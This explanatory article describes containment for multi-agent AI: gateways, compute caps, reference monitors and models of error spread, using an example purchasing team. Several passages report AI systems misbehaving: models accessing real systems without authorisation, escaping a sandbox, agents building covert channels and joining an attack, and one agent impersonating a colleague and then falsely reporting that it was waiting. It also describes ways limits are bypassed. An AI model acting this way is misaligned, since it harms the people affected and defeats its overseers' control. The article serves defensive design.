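# Runtime constraint layers and compute budgets as containment for multi-agent AI systems

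## What a containment boundary is meant to do

Containment of AI agents means limiting, from outside the model, how far the model's failures can reach. It has become a subject of its own since developers began running agents in groups, where one agent's mistake becomes another's input and the agents together may be able to do things that nobody intended any one of them to do. Engineers mainly use two methods: runtime constraint layers, which are software that checks the agents' actions as they happen, before they affect the outside world, and compute budgets, which cap the tokens, time and money the agents may use. Neither method changes the model. Engineers who use them assume that the model will sometimes fail, and want to limit the damage.

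### From a model to an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by writing a program that runs the model in a loop. In each round, the program sends the model a goal, a record of what has happened so far and a list of tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use one of the tools. If it requests a tool, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the record and starts the next round.

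A model acts by requesting tool calls, such as a search, a file write, or a payment. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, points out in *Agent Safety is a Box* that running the model does nothing by itself. If a model decides to pay a supplier, money moves only when a program outside the model acts on the model's text, and that program can refuse.

Models read and write text in tokens, each about the size of a short word, and providers meter and bill by the token. In the simplest loops, every round resends the whole record, so a late round costs more than an early one even if the model writes the same amount in both.

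A mid-sized company might use a team of four agents for purchasing. An orchestrator receives an order from an employee, say for forty office chairs, and divides the work. A price researcher looks for offers, a contract checker reads the suppliers' terms, and a buyer places the order. The four share a supplier database, a search tool and an allowance of 100,000 tokens for the job. Only the buyer can call the team's payment tool.

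### How agents are joined

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that exchange messages or share tools, files or memory. In the most common arrangement, which the purchasing team uses, an orchestrator hands out parts of a task to workers. Developers often choose this arrangement to save money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* describes a set-up in which an expensive model, Claude Fable 5, plans the work and cheaper Sonnet 5 agents carry it out. On a web-browsing test, this set-up reached 96 percent of Fable 5's solo performance at 46 percent of the cost.

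The arrangement also scales to large teams. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, a walled-off machine without internet access. The agents worked together through a shared code repository and database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work.

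Engineers call the pattern of who receives whose output the topology. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, write it as a table of zeros and ones, in which the entry *a*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 when the output of agent *j* goes into the text that agent *i* reads. Three common topologies are the chain, in which each agent passes its work to the next, the star, in which everything goes through a hub, and the mesh, in which every agent receives every other agent's output. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) compares a chain of twelve agents, a star in which four agents feed a judge, and a mesh of four peers who deliberate and then vote. With four agents, a mistake can spread along three one-way links in a chain and twelve in a full mesh.

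A diagram of the messages between agents can leave out the most important link, because agents also influence each other through shared data. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists a shared message pool as a separate structure from layered, centralised and decentralised ones, and shared files work in much the same way. If the price researcher enters a wrong price in the supplier database, the buyer may read it an hour later even though the two have never exchanged a message. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps two maps of a system, one of permissions, which pass down a tree from the agent that delegates to the agent that receives, and one of influence, which also runs sideways wherever one agent reads what another has written.

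How the agents interact also matters. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can call another like a tool, with a defined request and result, but struggle as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. The purchasing team is of the easier kind, although its shared database lets agents affect one another in ways its organisation chart doesn't show.

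### Where outside software can step in

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for governing agents in regulated businesses, places checks at four points in the loop. A gate examines an action before the program carries it out. A monitor watches the action as it runs and can interrupt it. An auditor compares the state before and after the action, so it can't prevent that action but can stop the next one. A router sends doubtful cases to a person. In Besanson's worked example, the gate holds any purchase of €50,000 or more for up to 600 seconds while it waits for a manager's decision, and the system denies the order if nobody answers in time.

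Other checks sit between agents, or between an agent and what it reads. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the research by five interfaces: between user and agent, agent and tool, decision and execution, one agent and another, and the whole system and its surroundings. Designers often combine several of these checks in a gateway that model calls and tool calls must pass through. In Brooker's version, the agent runs in a closed environment whose network settings block every way out except the gateway, which applies rules such as permitting a refund only if the amount is below 500.

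A runtime constraint layer is software that sits outside the model, checks actions or messages during a run, and can block, change or hold them. A compute envelope is a set of caps on the tokens, calls, time, money or sub-agents that a run may use. For example, the gateway in *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) limits each run to 100 model calls, 400 tool calls, 100 steps and 2,100 seconds, and any single tool call times out after 120 seconds.

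Neither phrase has a settled definition. Jing and colleagues note that different papers describe the same core idea as virtualisation, privilege separation or typed interfaces. The word "envelope" is used even more loosely. In *Diamond Agent* (2026), a system for running jobs on supercomputers, a "ResourceEnvelope" is closer to a request than to a cap. An AI drafts an estimate of the processors a job will need, and fixed rules then check and adjust it.

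The containment boundary is the line past which a failure inside the system is not supposed to spread. Designers can draw it around the buyer alone, all four purchasing agents, or the company's whole network, and they can nest one boundary inside another. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes nested boundaries that range from a process sandbox through file and network restrictions to rate limits and budget caps. It also notes that tighter containment reduces what the agent can do. For example, blocking all of a buyer's payments to prevent misspending also stops it from making purchases.

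### Limits and instructions

Suppose the company wants no payment above €5,000 without a manager's approval. It can write this rule into the buyer's prompt, the instructions the model reads at the start, or it can have the gateway refuse larger unapproved payments. The prompt sets a soft limit, which the agent is only told to respect, while the gateway sets a hard limit, which software outside the agent enforces. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* makes the same distinction between prompts and training, which shape what an agent tends to do, and controls on its environment, which determine what it can do.

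Even a strong tendency can fail when it is needed. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), which proposes formal budgets for agents, cites evidence that models often exceed a token budget stated in the prompt, especially a tight one. Besanson ranks the places to put a rule from least to most robust: the prompt, code in the program that dispatches actions, a check built into the tool, and a policy enforced wholly outside the agent's process.

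Attaching a cost to a violation, as in training by reward, does not turn a soft limit into a hard one either. Besanson shows this with a small calculation. Let a risky action bring a gain *G* with probability 1 − *ε*, and a violation with penalty *M* with probability *ε*. A safe action brings nothing. The risky action has the higher expected value whenever

(1 − *ε*)*G* − *εM* > 0, that is, whenever *ε* < *G*/(*G* + *M*).

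An agent that maximises expected reward will take a risk with a gain of 100 and a penalty of 9,900 whenever the chance of a violation is below one percent. A larger finite penalty lowers that threshold but never removes it, whereas a gate that refuses the action does.

An incident from the summer of 2026 shows that a sentence in a prompt can be a weak barrier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The prompt had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misconfiguration at an outside evaluator. Anthropic thinks the false statement may have made things worse by giving the models a reason to doubt that the systems they encountered were real. It now asks evaluators to verify isolation before every evaluation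 and to phrase limits as instructions rather than descriptions of the environment.

Prompts are still useful because an agent told the rules attempts fewer actions that the gate must refuse. This saves tokens and leaves fewer doubtful cases for people to review. Besanson counts this as a gain in efficiency and relies on the gate for prevention.

### Errors, consumption and capability

People who want to contain a group of agents may have quite different goals, and a measure that works for one goal can be irrelevant to another.

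The most obvious thing to contain is error, such as a false claim, a misread contract or a payment to the wrong account. An error becomes a cascade when it spreads through other agents or tools that rely on it, and Xie and colleagues report that even a minor inaccuracy can become a group's shared conclusion. Consumption is a separate problem, because the price researcher and the contract checker can use up all 100,000 tokens asking each other for clarification without stating anything false. *Token Budgets* (2026) collects 63 confirmed cases in which agent software overran its budget.

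Capability spreads when agents pass on or pool tools, permissions, skills or compute, so that some of them can do what they could not do alone. This is harder to see because each step can look normal. For example, the contract checker in the purchasing team has no access to the payment tool, but it can cause a payment if it can write to the database and the buyer pays whatever the database marks as approved. Zhan and colleagues describe a large case from July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another during internal security tests found a way to communicate. After the experiments were halted, newly started agents rebuilt the channel within two days. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

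Compute caps and action rules limit different kinds of harm. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes that rate limits reduce the impact of a compromised agent but cannot prevent a single high-impact action. A disastrous payment, for example, takes one tool call and perhaps a few hundred tokens. A rule on payments, however, does nothing to stop an endless search. It is harder to determine whether a compute cap also limits capability, because that depends on how much a group of agents can do with the compute it has.

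### Five conditions for a boundary that holds

The case for containment depends on the claim that a failure inside the boundary will stay inside, whatever its cause, if the enforcement meets five conditions.

Mediation requires every consequential effect to pass through a channel that software checks. Computer security researchers have called for this since the 1970s under the name "complete mediation". Zhan and colleagues build on it by giving their agents no passwords or device keys of their own, so the agents can act only through the checked channel. A single gap defeats mediation. For example, an agent could bypass the €5,000 rule at the payment tool if the search tool can also submit order forms on a supplier's website.

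A check that covers everything must still distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones, a condition called discrimination. This is easy for some rules, since comparing a payment with a €5,000 limit takes no judgement. But suppose the buyer pays €4,000 for chairs that cost half as much elsewhere, because the price researcher copied the wrong figure. The amount is within the limit, the supplier is genuine and the buyer is authorised to pay. Zhan and colleagues stress that faulty output can pass from agent to agent this way without any later agent exceeding its permissions. Refusing doubtful actions would block some legitimate work, and referring every case to a person is not a simple solution either. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93 percent of the permission requests they saw, and became less attentive as they saw more of them.

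For caps, the corresponding requirement is metering. The enforcer must measure the agents' usage early enough to refuse the next use. Ye and Tan point out that a model call's token count is available only after the call ends. If the purchasing team has used 98,000 tokens and the next call uses 6,000 more, exceeding the cap, a meter that counts tokens after each call can record the overrun and refuse the following call, but it can't prevent the overrun.

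Inheritance means that a limit on one agent also binds the agents to which it delegates work. Without it, an orchestrator that may not approve a payment could pass the job to a worker whose instructions lack the rule. Besanson calls this failure constraint laundering. Budgets have the same weakness. If an orchestrator with a budget of 100,000 tokens grants 100,000 to each of its three workers, together they can use 300,000. These failures can occur without any agent intending them, for example when one agent omits a rule while summarising a task for the next.

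Finally, a boundary needs separation, meaning that the agents cannot alter the enforcer. If the payment limit were an entry in the supplier database, which all four purchasing agents can edit, an agent trying hard to finish an order might raise it as a routine correction. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and expects more capable models to be better at finding routes that nobody thought to close. Separation also covers everything the enforcer depends on, because an agent that can rewrite any of those parts can get past a rule without changing it. In the system that Zhan and colleagues built, those parts are the operating system, the control program on each machine, the message broker, the central coordinator and the gateway.

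## How one error spreads through agents and tools

Suppose a job takes 50 tool calls, each call succeeds 99 percent of the time, and the job fails if any call fails. The chance that all 50 succeed is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or 60.5 percent. About four runs in ten fail, even though each tool would seem reliable if tested alone. With 100 calls, the chance of success drops to 36.6 percent. To finish a 50-call job 95 percent of the time, each call would have to succeed about 99.9 percent of the time.

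This arithmetic treats every failure as independent and final, which is too pessimistic for errors that are easy to see. When a search returns an error message, for example, an agent can try again. If a reviewer catches nine mistakes in ten and the agent then redoes those steps correctly, the failure rate per step falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and 95.1 percent of runs succeed. This is the usual argument for having one agent check another, and it is a good one, provided the reviewer can tell that the work is wrong.

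### When the second check reads the same record

Suppose the purchasing team's overpriced chairs normally cost about €50 each, but the price researcher stores €100 in the supplier database by mistake. A supplier then offers forty chairs for €4,000. The contract checker compares the offer with the stored price, finds that they agree and approves it. The buyer looks up the same entry and pays. Neither agent catches the error, because both compare the offer with the same wrong price. Checking another supplier's website would have been more likely to reveal the error than having a third agent read the database.

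Two reviewers who each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a hundred if they work from separate evidence. But the second reviewer may miss everything the first missed if both rely on the same wrong entry.

Agents can make the same mistakes even if they don't share a database. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that agents built on the same model tend to have the same biases, which makes them worse at correcting one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists six ways in which a group of agents can fail even when one organisation controls them all. Three are cascading errors; "monoculture collapse", in which similar models fail on the same input; and "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. The other three are garbled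 communication, wrong assumptions about what other agents know, and agents whose separate goals add up to a bad result for the group.

Agents may not correct an error even when the run's record contains evidence against it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs, but no response removed the faulty information or decision. Errors also tended to enter early, at a median of 18 percent of the way through the run. The median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67 percent of the run's length, which left plenty of time for other work to build on the error.

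Wang and colleagues describe one such run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

These percentages come from a sample of only failed runs, which leaves out every run that succeeded because one agent caught another's mistake. They therefore can't be used to estimate how often checking works. The annotator was a language model, Claude, which read each run in full and rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of the 95.

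### A model of adoption

Xie and colleagues use the mathematics of epidemics to predict how far an error will spread. They follow a single false claim through a team of agents. An agent has adopted the claim if its output asserts the claim or depends on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it.

Let *s*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* holds the claim at round *t*. The average of this number over all the agents is the error coverage, *S*(*t*). Two further numbers describe how the agents behave:

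- *β*, the transmission rate, is the probability that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given reader in one round.
- *δ*, the recovery rate, is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it in one round, whether by forgetting it, correcting itself or checking an outside source.

Now take two agents, *i* and *j*. In the table of links described earlier, *a*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if *i* reads *j*. The chance that *j* passes the claim to *i* in this round is *βa*<sub>ij</sub>*s*<sub>j</sub>(*t*), so the chance that it doesn't is 1 − *βa*<sub>ij</sub>*s*<sub>j</sub>(*t*). If the agents act independently, multiplying these last terms for every *j* gives the chance that nobody passes the claim on. Subtracting that product from 1 gives the chance that at least one agent does. The full update is

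*s*<sub>i</sub>(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) *s*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) + (1 − *s*<sub>i</sub>(*t*)) [1 − ∏<sub>j</sub> (1 − *βa*<sub>ij</sub>*s*<sub>j</sub>(*t*))].

The first term is the chance that the agent already held the claim and kept it, and the second is the chance that it has just picked it up.

Early on, when hardly any agent holds the claim, the equation becomes much simpler. The factor 1 − *s*<sub>i</sub> is close to 1, and the square bracket is close to the plain sum of *βa*<sub>ij</sub>*s*<sub>j</sub>. Writing *A* for the table of links and *I* for the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged, gives

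*s*(*t* + 1) ≈ [(1 − *δ*)*I* + *βA*] *s*(*t*).

Each round therefore multiplies the infection by roughly 1 − *δ* + *βρ*(*A*), where *ρ*(*A*) is the spectral radius of the table. The infection grows if this factor exceeds 1, which happens when

*βρ*(*A*) > *δ*.

The spectral radius measures how strongly a network feeds a signal back into itself. If every agent starts with the number 1, and each round its number becomes the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads, the spectral radius is the average factor by which the numbers grow per round in the long run. In a mesh of four agents, each reads the other three, so the numbers go 1, 3, 9, 27, and the spectral radius is 3. In a star, where three workers exchange messages only with a hub, it is √3, or about 1.7. An error can therefore spread widely in a denser network even if the agents are less persuasive.

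### A mesh of four agents

For a mesh, Xie and colleagues fitted *β* = 0.37 and *δ* = 0.025. With four agents, *βρ* is 0.37 × 3 = 1.11, more than forty times *δ*. The early growth factor is 0.975 + 1.11, or about 2.1, so a small infection roughly doubles every round.

In the full equation, the spread slows only a little as fewer uninfected agents remain. If one of the four agents starts with the false claim, coverage rises from 25 percent to 52 percent after one round, 76 percent after two and 89 percent after three.

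To stop the error from growing, the agents would have to be much more sceptical. The threshold is *β* = *δ*/*ρ* = 0.025/3, so transmission would have to fall below about 0.008. An agent that now accepts another agent's claim in 37 rounds out of 100 would have to do so in fewer than one. Even below the threshold, the error would fade slowly. At *β* = 0.005 the growth factor is 0.99, so the infection shrinks by only one percent per round. Raising the recovery rate *δ* alone can't stop growth in a mesh this dense, because at the present *β* it would have to exceed 1.11, and a probability can't be greater than 1.

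These numbers are less reliable than they look. The fit comes from a mesh of five agents, where the spectral radius is 4 and the threshold is closer to 0.006. More importantly, the "error" in that experiment was a random codeword, and an agent counted as infected when its output contained the exact string. Agents can't recognize a meaningless codeword as false, but they might notice a chair priced at twice the going rate, so one might expect real recovery rates to be higher.

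When Xie and colleagues refitted the model to logs of deliberate attacks on two mesh frameworks, they got a *β* of 0.363 and 0.270 and a recovery rate *δ* of only 0.002 and 0.010. The low recovery rate is therefore not just a product of the codeword. But attackers try to make their claims believable, so an honest mistake may be easier to spot.

The threshold is also a poor guide to how far an error will spread before the run ends. In a test with a message filter, fitted transmission in the AutoGen mesh fell to 0.05 and fitted recovery was zero, so the condition for growth still held. But coverage ended at 8 or 17 percent, depending on the filter's setting, compared with 76 percent without the filter. Xie and colleagues describe the threshold as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

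### A chain with a spectral radius of zero

The condition does worse on a chain. The chain in the calibration experiment had five agents and no links back. In the summing exercise, the agent at the top reads nobody, so its number becomes 0 after one round. The next agent's number becomes 0 a round later, and all five numbers are 0 after five rounds, so the spectral radius is 0.

Because *ρ* is 0 for a one-way chain, *βρ* is 0 for any *β*, and by the condition an error should never grow. But the fitted *β* for this chain was 0.92, with a *δ* of 0.005, and the fitted final coverage was 92 percent. In a single pass, an error at the top would reach the bottom with probability 0.92<sup>4</sup>, or about 72 percent, and it could also reach the bottom in later rounds.

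The update equation is accurate for the chain, with a mean squared error of 0.0008, as low as for any topology in the experiment. The spectral-radius condition drawn from it fails here because the spectral radius describes growth that can go on indefinitely, which requires a loop, and a chain has none. An error can still do harm if it reaches the last agent and that agent makes the payments. An engineer who compared designs by this condition alone would rate every one-way pipeline as perfectly safe, including one in which each agent accepts whatever it reads.

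For work that flows in one direction it makes more sense to add up paths. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measure how strongly each agent's output changes when they plant an error in its input. They multiply these responses along every route from the error to the final answer, and then add the routes together. With one kind of error and *W* for the table of responses, the total effect is governed by

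*I* + *W* + *W*<sup>2</sup> + … + *W*<sup>L</sup>,

where *L* is the length of the longest route. In a one-way workflow the sum stops by itself, so it needs no condition about long-run growth. A feedback loop with a fixed number of rounds fits too, once each round counts as a separate set of agents.

Suppose a wrong price in the database affects both the buyer and the contract checker with strength 0.6, and a wrong approval from the checker affects the buyer with strength 0.5. The direct route contributes 0.6 and the route through the checker contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the total effect on the buyer is 0.9. A reviewer that reads the same bad record can increase the error's effect, because its approval becomes another route for the error.

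Yu and colleagues tested the method on three Qwen models and six kinds of workflow. Its predictions of which conditions were most susceptible had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, compared with 0.47 for a regression that ignored the step-by-step structure. They also model errors in an input that all agents share, such as a wrong database entry, separately from errors at a single agent, such as a wrong private message. However, their scores measure how much the content changes, and a large change doesn't necessarily mean the final answer is wrong.

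A chain of agents can be dangerous even if it only preserves an error. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) uses a ratio that is below one when the chain weakens an error, near one when it preserves the error, and above one when it strengthens it. The company buying chairs would still overpay if the ratio were near one.

### What happened in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues also planted an error in six widely used frameworks for building agent teams. They put the error, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the standing instructions of the agent that started the work. In five of the frameworks, every agent had adopted it by the end. In the sixth, LangChain, adoption averaged 89.2 percent. Some of the teams had an agent whose only job was to review the others' work, but this didn't reliably stop the spread.

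How coverage grew depended on the topology. In the chains, it rose one agent at a time. In the stars, it jumped as soon as the hub adopted the notice. In the meshes, contamination spread within three steps.

Agents don't believe everything they read, though they have good reason to trust their own standing instructions. When the same researchers put a bare false claim in an ordinary message instead, it reached the final result in almost no runs in most settings, although it did so in 46.7 percent of runs with one combination of framework and task. Claims disguised to look legitimate got through far more often. Outside one framework, CrewAI, their success rates were mostly between 85 and 100 percent. Where an error comes from and how credible it looks may therefore matter as much as how the agents are connected. The price researcher's mistake is closer to the worrying, credible kind, because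 the other agents have every reason to treat the supplier database as reliable.

In a star, an error spreads much further when it starts at the hub. In both star frameworks, an error planted at the hub reached 100 percent of the team, while one planted at a worker reached 9.7 percent in LangGraph and 15.9 percent in CrewAI. The hub passes its errors directly to every worker, but a worker's error has to get past the hub before it reaches anyone else. This suggests that the purchasing team would benefit more from checking the orchestrator's instructions than from applying the same check to one worker's report. The supplier database deserves similar attention because it acts as a hub, even though it isn't an agent.

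LangGraph and CrewAI both use a star topology, but the disguised claims that succeeded in nearly every LangGraph run succeeded in only about a third to a half of CrewAI runs. The success rate evidently depends on how the hub routes and reuses messages as well as on topology.

In the same experiments, a correction at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 "polluted rounds", one at step 4 after 2.9 and one at step 6 after 3.9. These figures support the claim that an early correction leaves less to find and redo. Xie and colleagues make a stronger claim, that late correction is harder because it has to overcome the plans, code and tests that agree with the error, which they call "consensus inertia". That is plausible, but the figures don't quite establish it. They measure how much contaminated material had built up before the correction, which is almost bound to increase with time, rather than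 how hard the error was to put right.

### What the factors 17.2 and 4.4 measure

The largest controlled comparison suggests that designers should not avoid hubs, even though hubs can spread errors so efficiently. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 configurations, which combined nine models with five arrangements of agents across six sets of tasks, ranging from financial analysis to crafting objects in Minecraft. All arrangements had the same tools and a matched token budget.

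The arrangements were a single agent; independent agents, whose outputs a program joins without comparing; a centralised team with an orchestrator; a decentralised team whose members debate; and a hybrid with an orchestrator and direct messages between workers. The result that has drawn attention is that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a centralised team.

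The two figures are *trace-level* factors. Kim and colleagues define them as the extra computation that arises from coordination failures between agents, and estimate them by analysing the tokens in the records of the runs. They don't mean that independent agents give 17 times as many wrong answers. The single agent already failed 53.4 percent of tasks on average, so 17 times as many failures would exceed 100 percent.

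Their separate *task-level* factor is what most readers will have in mind. It divides a team's rate of failed tasks by the single agent's rate. They put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the same paper imply slightly lower values:

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Trace-level factor | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
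| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

On this measure, independent agents failed 18 percent more often than a single agent, while the other teams failed about as often as one. That is still a reason to prefer some form of cross-checking, but the difference is much smaller than the gap between 17.2 and 4.4.

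Using 17.2 as evidence about cascades has a further problem: the independent agents never read one another's work, so the factor can't reflect an error spreading from agent to agent, as a wrong price spreads through the purchasing team. The factor is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own count of coordination failures, which is zero for independent agents because they don't coordinate. When Kim and colleagues included the trace-level factor in a regression with other measurements, its main effect on performance was indistinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.658). They conclude that efficiency and overhead explain the differences between arrangements better than error propagation does.

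The study has better evidence that checking reduces errors. When an orchestrator or a debate tested the agents' claims, factual errors fell by an average of 22.7 percent relative to a single agent, and by 31.4 percent on the financial tasks, where numbers are easy to compare. Among independent agents, factual errors rose by 4.6 percent. An orchestrator was especially good at preventing omissions, such as forgetting a fact established earlier. More channels didn't always help, since the hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, at 12.4 percent, and made more numerical errors than a centralised team.

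A hub can catch a worker's error, but it can also spread its own to the workers. The hub-and-leaf experiment and the scaling study are consistent because they look at errors that start in different places. Catching errors takes extra turns, however. The centralised teams took 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and solved no more tasks overall. Success rose by 80.8 percent in relative terms on the financial work, but fell by 50.3 percent on the Minecraft planning tasks because each step depended on the one before.

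Not all the findings carry over to other models. In a later check on a web-browsing benchmark, independent agents did worse than a single agent when both used GPT-5.2, but slightly better when both used Gemini 3.0 Pro or Gemini 3.0 Flash. All of these models are well behind those of late 2026, so the ranking of arrangements is safer to use than any particular ratio, though it also needs retesting.

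### Depth, lost findings and a clean record

Designers can also add layers by placing an orchestrator above other orchestrators. Each added layer can stop false claims but can also lose accurate information. For example, if the contract checker finds a clause that forbids returns but a summary omits it, the buyer makes a mistake even though no agent has said anything false.

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) works out this trade-off. The team is a tree in which agents at the bottom discover *N* findings, each agent above them summarises what it receives, and the agent at the top, called the root, writes the answer. The yield is the expected number of findings that survive to the root.

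Assume that an agent with *b* items to summarise keeps any given one with probability *Cb*<sup>−γ</sup>. Here *C* is the chance that an item survives when it has no competition, and *γ* measures how quickly crowding makes things worse. In a tree with *k* tiers in which every agent reads *b* items, there are *N* = *b*<sup>k</sup> findings. Each has to survive *k* summaries, so its chance is (*Cb*<sup>−γ</sup>)<sup>k</sup>, which equals *C*<sup>k</sup>*N*<sup>−γ</sup>. Multiplying by *N* gives the yield:

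*Y* = *C*<sup>k</sup> *N*<sup>1−γ</sup>.

Only the *C*<sup>k</sup> term in this formula depends on the shape of the tree, and since *C* can't exceed 1, adding tiers can't preserve more findings and may lose some. Under these assumptions, having to summarise more often exactly cancels the benefit of giving each agent a smaller, cleaner body of text, which is a common justification for delegation. Each added tier then multiplies the result by another factor of *C*.

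He estimates *γ* at 0.34 from 600 records of research agents at work, and *C* at 0.571 from 16,082 cases in which an agent wrote its next turn after a search returned results. A worker may also misunderstand its brief. To estimate how often this happens, He uses MAST, an earlier collection of 1,642 recorded multi-agent runs annotated for fourteen kinds of failure. MAST groups these into faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents and failures of verification, and each group appears in more than half of the runs. The fit suggests that workers misunderstand about one brief in sixteen, although it depends largely on a single framework.

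Overall, each tier after the first keeps 53.6 percent of the findings, so two tiers deliver about half of what a single flat agent would, and three deliver 28.7 percent. The true loss is probably smaller, because the estimate counts a useless search result as lost even when an agent sensibly ignores it, and counts a worker that misreads its brief as having produced nothing.

What depth buys is a cleaner record at the top. The root's text persists through the whole task, so an error that gets into it stays, while a worker's text disappears when the worker finishes. If each item that the root reads has a probability *ε* of being wrong, the chance that its record stays clean is

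(1 − *ε*)<sup>*N*<sup>1/k</sup></sup>,

because a root with *k* tiers reads only *N*<sup>1/k</sup> summaries. Take 100 findings and an error rate of 2 percent. A flat agent reads all 100 items and has a 13 percent chance of a clean record. With two tiers the root reads ten summaries, and the chance rises to 82 percent. With three it is 91 percent, but by then most of the findings have gone. Multiplying yield by the chance of a clean record makes two tiers best in this example, and He finds an optimum of two or three tiers for realistic workloads. Practice is flatter still. Of 7,244 recorded sessions with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, only 7.8 percent ever started a sub-agent, and none went a level deeper.

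The case for integrity generously assumes that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. If a summary is instead wrong whenever any of its ten findings is wrong, each summary is correct with probability 0.98<sup>10</sup>, and all ten are correct with probability 0.98<sup>100</sup>, the same 13 percent as for the flat agent. Real summaries fall between these cases because they drop some errors along with some facts. An extra tier protects the root only as far as its agents leave errors out. If the price researcher's report repeats the wrong price, the orchestrator still gets the price wrong, even though it has less to read.

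## Rules enforced at the tool call

An error that has passed through every agent in the purchasing team does no damage outside the team until one of them calls a tool. The tool call is therefore a natural place for a last check, and engineers have had a design for such a check for fifty years.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) advised the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The main danger was a user who wrote programs to take over the machine's controls. The design associated with this work is the reference monitor, software that checks requests to read or change anything protected. It must check every request, the programs it governs must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough to test thoroughly. The first two requirements match the conditions of mediation and separation. The third is a reason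 to prefer simple rules to a second language model, whose behaviour nobody can test exhaustively.

Anderson also warned that engineers are unlikely to secure a system by adding controls after building it, because they can't tell whether they have covered every place that needs one. The warning applies to agents too. In *ActPlane* (2026), pattern-matching rules at the tool call handled only 45.3 percent of 190 test runs correctly, because some effects occur outside the visible call.

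### One payment from request to log

Suppose the buyer is about to pay a supplier €4,000 for forty chairs. The model writes a request that lists the payment tool, the supplier's account, the amount and the order number. The program running the agent sends this request to the gateway, which is the only route to the bank.

The gateway first identifies the caller from the session's login credentials. It ignores anything the model wrote about its own identity, since a model can write that it is the finance director. One identity isn't enough in a team of agents, so Besanson records the person who started the work, every agent in the chain of delegation, the agent that chose the action and the agent that issued the call.

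Next, the gateway looks up the rules for the payment tool and checks the request against each one. It can then allow the payment, refuse it or hold it for a manager. If the manager changes a held request, for example by correcting the account number, the gateway in Besanson's design checks the new version from the start.

The gateway calls the bank only after that. If it refuses the request, the buyer receives an error message that names the rule, and can try something else. Either way, the gateway logs the request, the rules it evaluated and their results. Besanson wrote a program that reads such a log and checks whether every applicable rule ran at the right point and had the right response. The program doesn't need access to the model or its prompts.

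### What a refund rule checks

Brooker writes his rule for refunds below 500 in Cedar, a language for access policies. In simplified form it is:

```
permit   refund
when     caller = refund-agent
and      amount < 500
```

A rule that allows only refunds under 500 applies regardless of what the agent has read or concluded. It checks the caller, the tool and the amount, but not the price the customer paid or whether the customer has already had a refund. An agent stuck in a loop could therefore refund 400 for the same order ten times without breaking the rule.

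Brooker also describes a stricter policy that allows only one refund per order and caps it at the purchase price. To enforce this, the gateway must look up the order and keep a record of earlier refunds. Much of the difficulty in writing good rules comes from needing facts that aren't in the request.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a more general language for rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the enforcement is to ask the user. The other possible enforcements are to stop the agent, run a fixed action, or have the model reconsider. A check can be any function that returns true or false, so it can consult a list or a database as well as the request.

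One test of the rule language used a simulated household robot. For example, a rule stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not listed as allowed to get wet. With rules like this in place, the robot carried out none of the hazardous instructions in ten categories, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62 to 54.26 percent. Each check took one to three milliseconds, while runs took 10 to 25 seconds.

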